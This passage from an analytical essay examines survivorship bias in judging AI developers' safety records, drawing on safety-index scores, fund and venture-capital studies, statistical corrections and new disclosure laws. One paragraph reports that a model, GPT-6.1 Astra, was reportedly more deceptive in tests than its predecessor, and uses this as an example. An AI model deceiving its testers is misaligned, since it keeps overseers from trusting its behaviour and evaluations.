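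DeepSeek also shows that an index's membership rule can be a poor measure of whether a company has survived. The institute judged the companies' models partly by their rank on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but it released its V4 model soon afterwards. A strict top-ten rule would have removed an active, well-funded developer from the index because of the timing of one release. Luck also affects leaderboard ranks, and therefore which companies are selected.

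No company left between the winter and summer editions, so the effect of leaving is zero. When the letter grades are converted to the institute's number scale, the average for the eight returning companies fell from 1.41 to 1.13. Adding Mistral, which received an F, lowered the overall average by another 0.13.

However, letter grades exaggerate this decline. A D− is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0, with no grade in between. xAI and DeepSeek both went from D to F and account for most of the fall, but xAI's score of 0.65 was just below a D−. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept its old grade. An analyst should compare the numerical scores from both editions and use the letters only when those scores are unavailable.

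The institute changed its test less than the transparency researchers changed theirs. It kept 35 indicators, added two (one on major safety incidents and one on military use), and added one reviewer to its panel. This makes the returning companies' scores easier to compare across editions. However, both new indicators fall under the same graded area, out of six, and could have affected some companies much more than others.

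xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition, and its silence in 2026 may have cost it some credit. It was still a member and still received a score, so an analyst would find no departure to record. A study that tracks only who leaves would miss this kind of withdrawal. It should therefore also record, for each edition, whether a company supplied any information itself.

### Why the bias grows with time

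In the transparency index, the effect of departures was small enough to be due to chance. Fund research suggests that survivorship bias is hard to detect in a short record. In Carhart and colleagues' data, leaving out dead funds overstated the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. An error of 1 point a year compounds to about 16 percent over 15 years.

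The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds seem to close after several poor years, so an older result has figured in more decisions about closure than a recent one. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, every year's average would have the same bias, and a longer sample would not increase it.

In a hypothetical group of eight developers, each has a good or a bad year in each of three years, and each of the eight possible histories occurs once. A developer closes after two bad years in a row, which leaves five survivors. Of these, four (80 percent) had a good second year and three (60 percent) had a good third year, although the true chance of a good year was always 50 percent. The second year's results are more distorted because they counted towards two decisions about closure, one after the second year and one after the third.

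Other studies of American funds have found biases of similar size. According to a 1997 draft by Mark Carhart, Malkiel found a bias of 1.4 points a year among funds that had survived for ten years. Dimensional, a fund company, puts the figure at 0.60 points for the median fund from 1991 to 2020, after adjusting for risk, in *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* For Elton and colleagues' cohort, Carhart's draft gives a range of zero to two points, depending on the measure of performance. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) cites a range of 0.71 to 0.91 points for one of those measures.

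These fund figures do not apply to AI developers, whose scores are not annual returns and whose turnover is much faster. Five of 14 companies left the transparency index in about 19 months, while funds disappeared at 3.6 percent a year. Survivorship bias in capability records probably still grows with the period covered, because a wealthy developer can survive one weak model but perhaps not three. A comparison of this year's models may therefore contain little of this bias, while a history of the field since 2018 that includes only today's developers could contain a lot.

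For transparency or safety scores, the bias would grow in this way only if poor scores, or the practices behind them, caused companies to drop out. None of the departures from the two indices is evidence that this happened.

### When the leavers' last scores are too low

Adding failed companies back into the average to correct for survivorship bias can create an error in the opposite direction, which Linnainmaa calls reverse survivorship bias. A fund closes after poor results, which come partly from low skill and partly from bad luck. If the fund had continued, its luck would probably have been better. Because its record ends at a low point, it understates the fund's skill, and no similar mechanism removes funds that have merely been lucky.

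In the invented industry that illustrated Jovanovic's model, a firm whose first result is 30 should estimate its true productivity at 46. If it closes then, its record will stay at 30, which is 16 points below that estimate. After four years, a firm's own results count for half of its estimate, so a firm that closes with an estimate of 46 has an average result of 42, which is only 4 points below. Reverse survivorship bias is therefore worst for developers that fail young.

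Linnainmaa estimated the size of this bias with data on 2,599 American share funds that started in 1984 or later. He built a model in which investors learn about each fund's skill from its returns, and fitted it to the pattern of closures and returns in the data. The average fund's measured risk-adjusted performance was −0.71 percent a year, but he estimated average true skill at 0.05 percent. The difference is 0.76 points a year, and two other ways of adjusting for risk gave 0.83 and 0.85. This is about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias that researchers had worked to remove. The finding is less direct, though, because true skill can't be observed and the estimate depends on the model.

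The error arises when an analyst averages each fund's record and then gives every fund equal weight. Linnainmaa compares this to families that stop having children after their first boy. Half of all the children will be girls, but the average family's share of girls will be only 31 percent, because half the families have one boy and no girls. Counting all the children together avoids the problem. For developers, the equivalent is to add up all the crashes and all the miles, as in the combined rate for Waymo and Cruise, instead of averaging each company's rate. However, developers with long lives and many miles then dominate the result.

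In a cohort study of AI developers, the correction to a departing developer's last score should depend on why it left. If a developer lost its funding after a weak model, its last score is probably too low, and comparing it with the developers that stayed will exaggerate how much worse it was. Microsoft's score of 62 in the transparency index needs no such correction, because the company did not leave over a poor result. BigCode and its partners had the highest score when they left, so luck is more likely to have raised their last result than lowered it.

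Whether to correct the average also depends on its purpose. Linnainmaa notes that his correction does not apply to the returns investors could earn, because investors did suffer the bad luck of the funds that closed. Likewise, people who used a failed developer's last model were exposed to that model as it was, so an estimate of the risk they faced should use the developer's unadjusted record. However, an estimate of how well the developer's staff would do at their next company should allow for bad luck.

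## What survivors can and cannot tell us about other developers

Most developers that have exited have no last score to adjust, so outsiders have to reason from the survivors. How much they can infer depends on what they want to claim.

### What one survivor can prove

A single example proves that something is possible. Anthropic publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions its chatbot receives before each conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave, and the Future of Life Institute calls its transparency industry-leading. Anthropic is also one of the most capable developers, so a leading developer can be this open. Survivorship bias cannot weaken that conclusion, because it holds however many other developers tried the same thing and failed.

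A single failure is enough to show that a method does not always work. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly more deceptive in tests than the model before it. If so, OpenAI's training methods do not make every new model more honest than the last, though one case does not show how often they fail.

An example proves only what is possible in similar circumstances. Anthropic is one of the two best-funded developers, so its practices are a poor guide to what a company with $20 million can afford. Smaller companies are better evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies on severe risks, including the coding start-up Magic as well as Microsoft and Google DeepMind. A start-up can therefore write such a policy, though carrying it out costs far more.

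The absence of a practice among surviving developers does not prove that it is impossible. If no survivor spends six months testing each model before release, perhaps no developer ever tried it, or perhaps every developer that tried it ran out of money. Wald had the same difficulty interpreting a part of the plane where no returning aircraft had a hole.

### Claims that need the missing developers

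Data on survivors alone also cannot show that safety work helps a developer survive. Suppose ten developers survived and 30 exited, and nine of the survivors have a safety team. If 27 of the developers that exited also had a team, the survival rate was 25 percent both with and without a team. If only nine of them had a team, half the developers with a team survived, compared with about 5 percent of those without. The data on survivors are the same in both cases. Even the second result would not prove that safety teams helped developers survive, because rich developers can afford a team and are also less likely to fail.

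It is even harder to infer from survivors how other developers behave under financial pressure. Trout argues that firms with thin margins neglect safety. That argument applies to developers that are running out of money, and most survivors have never been in that position. A few have come close and recovered, but they may have handled the crisis better than the developers that failed.

| Claim | Can survivors settle it? | What else it needs |
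|---|---|---|
| A leading developer can publish its system prompts | Yes, with one case | Nothing |
| A training method can produce a deceptive model | Yes, with one case | Nothing |
| Developers have a certain average safety score | No | Scores for the missing developers, or an assumption about them |
| Safety work helps developers survive | No | The same facts about exiters, and a way to separate safety from wealth |
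| Developers short of money cut their testing | No | Records from developers' last months |

Statisticians can do most about the claim on averages. They have three main corrections, and each replaces the missing scores with a different assumption.

### Weighting

Weighting counts some survivors more heavily than others, so that together they resemble the entry cohort. Suppose 20 developers start, ten with rich parent companies and ten independent. Eight of those with rich parents survive and average 60 points. Only two independents survive, and they average 40. The average for all ten survivors is 56. An analyst can correct it in four steps:

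1. List the whole entry cohort, with features that outsiders can find for every developer, such as ownership.
2. Calculate the survival rate in each group, here 80 and 20 percent.
3. Give each survivor a weight of 1 divided by its group's survival rate. Developers with rich parents get 1.25 and independents get 5.
4. Take the weighted average: (8 × 1.25 × 60 + 2 × 5 × 40) / 20 = 50.

Weighting assumes that within each group, the developers that exited would have scored the same on average as those that survived. If the eight missing independents would have averaged 30, the true average for all 20 is 46, and weighting has removed only six of the ten points of bias. Adding features such as country, founding year and type of customer can make the assumption more plausible. But if investors punished developers for being careful, those that exited will differ from survivors even when all those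 features match.

Weighting also makes the result less precise. Each independent survivor now represents five developers, and the weighted average is about as reliable as a simple average of six or seven developers. If all ten independents had exited, weighting could not correct for their absence, because there would be no independent survivors to weight.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a correction that allows exiters to differ from survivors in ways nobody recorded. He treated selection as an ordinary omitted-variable problem, in which the analyst can estimate the missing variable and add it to the regression. He applied the method to women's employment, where researchers see wages only for women with jobs.

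For developers, the missing variable is the unrecorded advantages that help some of them survive, such as a gifted founder. Where survival is easy, nearly everyone survives and the survivors are ordinary. Where it is hard, the survivors have unusually large advantages. If those advantages go together with better scores, then:

survivors' average score = average for all developers + c × λ

Here λ (lambda) is the survivors' average advantage in standard deviations, and c is the number of points corresponding to each standard deviation of advantage.

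Suppose half of all developers work in a country that subsidises them, where 80 percent survive, and half in a country that doesn't, where 40 percent survive. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate each developer's chance of surviving from facts known about the whole cohort, in this case only the country.
2. Convert those chances into λ. If the advantages follow a bell curve, λ is 0.35 at 80 percent survival and 0.97 at 40 percent.
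3. Compare the survivors' scores. Say they average 51.7 in the subsidised country and 54.8 in the other. The difference of 3.1 points, divided by the difference of 0.62 in λ, gives c = 5.
4. Work back to λ = 0, where every developer would survive: 51.7 − 5 × 0.35 is about 50, which is the estimate for the whole cohort.

The calculation works only if the subsidy affects survival and is otherwise unrelated to safety scores. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. *Identification of Models of the Labor Market* (French and Taber, 2010) explains how such restrictions make it possible to recover models of this type from data. Suppose the subsidy comes with safety conditions that raise every recipient's score by 3 points. The survivors then average 54.7 in one country and 54.8 in the other, so the analyst concludes that there was hardly any selection and puts the average for all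 developers at nearly 55, when the true figure is 51.5.

A real state subsidy would probably fail this test. Governments that pay subsidies may attach conditions, prefer applicants that already look responsible, or regulate AI differently from governments that don't. The money can also pay for safety staff. Political support may not even help much with survival, since Aleph Alpha had it and still lost its independence.

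A funding slump is a better candidate. Venture capital for AI slumped after 2021, and it was partly luck whether a developer needed new money in the worst year. A shortage of cash can also lead a developer to cut its testing, but an analyst could avoid this problem by scoring the survivors on documents written before the slump, which it cannot have changed. The analyst would still have to assume that careful and careless developers were equally likely to need money in the worst year.

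The small number of developers is a harder problem to fix. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and each country has five survivors, luck alone produces differences between the two averages with a standard deviation of about 6 points, twice the difference that the whole correction depends on. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 80 survivors in each country.

An analyst who lacks a factor that affects survival but not the outcome being studied (an exclusion restriction) can assume a normal distribution instead, but the answer then depends on an assumption that nobody can check. *Sample Selection Models Without Exclusion Restrictions* (Honoré and Hu, 2021) studies what researchers can still learn without such a factor if they accept a range of possible answers.

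### A correction that changed the answer

Venture capital is the closest precedent to AI developers in which a selection model made a large difference. Outsiders learn what a private company is worth only when it raises new money, goes public or is sold, and all of these are more likely after it has done well. Cochrane (2005), in *The risk and return of venture capital*, used data on 16,613 funding rounds at 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. He could calculate a return for only about 22 percent of the investments in his main sample. Almost half were in companies that were still private at the end of the period.

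He explains the method by starting with an extreme case. Suppose every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Outsiders then see only tenfold returns. From these they can work out the rule for going public, but they learn nothing about the typical investment. By following the share of companies that go public each year over several years, however, an analyst can estimate both the average return and how widely returns vary. If 10 percent go public in the first year, for example, the best 10 percent of investments grew at least tenfold in that time.

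Real companies do not all go public at the same value, so Cochrane assumed that the chance of going public rises smoothly with value and that companies with very low values might close. He then searched for the combination of average return, spread of returns and selection rule that best fitted the data. Companies left the sample slowly and steadily. Most would soon have gone public if the average return were high, so the slow exits suggested a low average and a very wide spread.

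| Average return | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Log return (compound growth) | 108% | 15% |
| Arithmetic return | 698% | 59% |

The arithmetic average remains high because a few investments pay off enormously. The two columns are not quite comparable because the uncorrected figures appear to cover the whole period until the companies went public or were sold, while the corrected ones are yearly. Even so, the correction reduced the average log return from an extraordinary level to about the American stock market's 15.9 percent over those years.

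Cochrane had to make the strong assumption that a company's chance of going public depends on how much its value has grown and not on how long the growth took. He concedes that this is unrealistic for very short and very long periods. To check how much the still-private companies mattered, he also treated them all as worthless in June 2000. That raised the share of failed investments from 9 to 58 percent, but the results stayed broadly similar.

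Other reasonable methods give different figures. An earlier version of *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* put the corrected log return at about 7 percent. Cochrane reports that another economist, Peng, applied a form of weighting to much the same data and found an average compound return of 55 percent, though for an index rather than individual companies. *Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2014) used a later model and, after allowing for market risk, found markedly lower returns than previous studies had. Researchers can therefore be confident that the uncorrected average was far too high, but much less confident about the correct figure.

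Survivorship bias is harder to correct in AI developers' safety scores than in investment returns. In venture capital, a company's value is the main factor determining whether researchers can observe that value, so Cochrane could learn about it from the timing of exits. The timing of AI developers' exits may be evidence of their commercial strength, but it is not evidence of their safety unless careful developers are known to fail more or less often than careless ones.

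### Bounds

An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can calculate bounds, as Wald did when he wanted to assume less. The nine scores in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index add up to 11.47, for an average of 1.27. Suppose nine other developers were not rated. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, so the average for all 18 could be as low as 11.47/18, or 0.64, if the unrated developers all scored 0, and as high as (11.47 + 9 × 4.3)/18, or 2.79, if they all scored 4.3.

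The width of this range is the share of developers that are missing times the length of the scale, or 0.5 × 4.3 = 2.15. It can be narrowed only by learning more about the missing developers or making assumptions about them, not by grading the nine rated companies more accurately.

Seven of the twelve developers on METR's list are not in the index: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Suppose the nine unrated developers are these seven and two that exited and left no policy. It would be defensible to assume that none of the nine would have beaten Anthropic's 2.66, since the index rewards research, testing and documentation that few companies can match. A minimum of 0.65 for the seven would also be fairly reasonable, as that is the score of xAI, the lowest-scoring company in the index with a published policy.

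| Assumption about the unrated developers | Average for all 18 | What the assumption rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 to 2.79 | Nothing |
| None would score above 2.66 | 0.64 to 1.97 | An exceptionally careful developer that failed or went unnoticed |
| As above, and the seven with policies would score at least 0.65 | 0.89 to 1.97 | A published policy with even less behind it than xAI's |
| On average they would score no higher than the rated nine | 0.64 to 1.27 | Any chance that the rated companies make the field look worse than it is |

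The two assumptions in the third row halve the range, and the minimum of 0.65 is the weaker one. METR checked the policies for nine common elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting development. xAI's policy has six of the nine, but Naver's and NVIDIA's have five and Cohere's has four. Without the minimum for those last three, the lower bound falls from 0.89 to 0.78.

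The last row gives the narrowest range, but its assumption that companies in the public record are at least as safe as the rest is the hardest to defend, because that is often what an analyst wants to find out. Under the assumptions in the third row, the rated companies could be anywhere from 0.38 points better than the full group to 0.69 points worse, so even the direction of the bias is unknown.

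### What exited developers leave behind

Without any assumptions, scoring each additional developer would narrow the range by 4.3/18, or 0.24 points. Developers that have exited leave several kinds of evidence that could be used to score them, but each kind covers some exits much better than others.

Court and bankruptcy files can contain facts that no company would publish. Character.AI's bankruptcy revealed its monthly losses and the terms on which rivals took its staff and technology. But a developer appears in bankruptcy court only if it has debts it can't pay and assets worth dividing. One that winds down quietly, or loses its staff through a licence-and-hire deal, may never appear there. Lawsuits require a victim who can identify the product and a defendant worth suing, and they often settle before anyone testifies.

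Regulators can demand documents, so their reports are often the most detailed evidence available. But regulators choose cases for their own purposes. The CMA examined Inflection because Microsoft had hired its staff, and it asked about competition, not how Inflection tested its models. The NTSB investigated Uber's programme because someone had died.

Former employees may know which warnings managers ignored, but those who speak are more likely to be angry, or to have little money at stake, than those who stay silent. Many former employees now work for competitors that would not welcome the publicity. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement, and contracts like that can remain in force after a developer closes if a buyer takes them over.

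Researchers can run current tests on an exited developer's model, and compare it with a survivor's under the same conditions, only if the developer released downloadable weights. These tests measure the model rather than the company. Of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index, four are scores on safety benchmarks that a researcher could calculate from weights alone. Most of the others concern policies, staff, disclosure and external testing. Weights also don't include filters that ran on the developer's servers, so an old model may do worse in a test than the product its customers used.

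After a bankruptcy or a fatal crash, lawyers and journalists read internal messages that would stay private at a healthy company. Comparing those messages with a survivor's press releases would make the company that exited look worse even if the two had behaved identically. A fairer comparison uses the same type of source for both. For example, families have brought wrongful-death claims against OpenAI and Google as well as Character.AI, so a researcher could compare what the court files contain about each company's response to early warnings.

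Imperfect sources can at least help estimate how many developers have exited. If 12 exited developers appear in court files, 10 appear in former employees' career histories, and 4 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. This method works only if appearing in one source makes a developer no more likely to appear in the other. Prominent failures tend to appear in both, so the true total is probably higher.

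### Laws that apply above a revenue threshold

New laws will produce better records than voluntary disclosure does, but mostly for developers that are already successful. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It covers "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York use the same revenue threshold.

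| Duty under the Illinois act | All frontier developers | Large ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about each new model | Yes | |
| Report of a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Yes | |
| Published framework for catastrophic risks | | Yes |
| Summaries of risk assessments | | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | | Yes |

The law therefore creates some records for less successful developers, but it penalizes only large developers for failing to report an incident. Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow and would probably exclude the harm that families alleged against Character.AI.

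The computing threshold may exclude more failed developers than the revenue threshold does. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ calculations today, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Inflection's 2024 models almost certainly did not exceed that number. Even a developer that had raised billions and trained an enormous model would escape the audit if it had little revenue and no rich affiliate.

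The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, which matters for developers in decline. Suppose a developer earns $600 million in 2028 and $400 million in 2029, then closes at the end of 2030. The law requires an audit in 2029 but not in 2030, so there would be no audit from the developer's final year, when it was most tempted to cut corners.

There is still a good case for thresholds. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching products, and audit requirements would then cause exits themselves. They also point out that revenue and computing power are easier to measure than danger, and that companies can predict whether a rule based on them will apply. Their definition of frontier AI covers systems no more than a year behind the best. This avoids selecting for high revenue, but a struggling developer would still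 drop out by falling behind.

### Keeping records after a developer closes

The Illinois act requires a large developer to keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it names nobody to take over this duty if the company closes. The state receives a redacted copy and must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which researchers could use as an entry cohort. They will learn less about incidents, because the act exempts incident reports from freedom-of-information requests and the state's yearly summary will be anonymous.

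*Article 18* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep their technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Each member state must decide how the documentation will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or ceases activity, so the article's value will depend on those decisions. The article has no revenue threshold, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those listed in the act's annexes, and not every general-purpose model. It applies from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

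A failing company has neither the staff nor the motive to organise its archives, so a better arrangement would have developers deposit test results, incident logs and full audit reports with a regulator or an independent custodian as they produce them. Storing files costs far less than an audit, so this duty could apply to developers with revenue well below $500 million. Developers that once crossed that threshold could remain subject to audits for two or three years after falling below it.

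Sales and licence-and-hire deals need their own rule, because the people and the technology can move while the files stay with a company that has neither. The rule could require a buyer or licensee to preserve the safety records for the technology it buys or licenses. In a bankruptcy, the court could bar creditors from selling or destroying those records. A short closing statement with the date, the reason for leaving, the last test results and any known incidents would also give researchers most of what a cohort study needs.

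Preserving model weights would allow new tests years later, but it is riskier than preserving documents because a thief could run the model. The custodian of a dangerous model would need security as good as a leading developer's. Preserving any kind of record may also lead employees to write down fewer concerns, if they expect outsiders to read them after a failure. Sealing the files for several years, or giving researchers access only to coded data, would reduce that problem but delay the answer.
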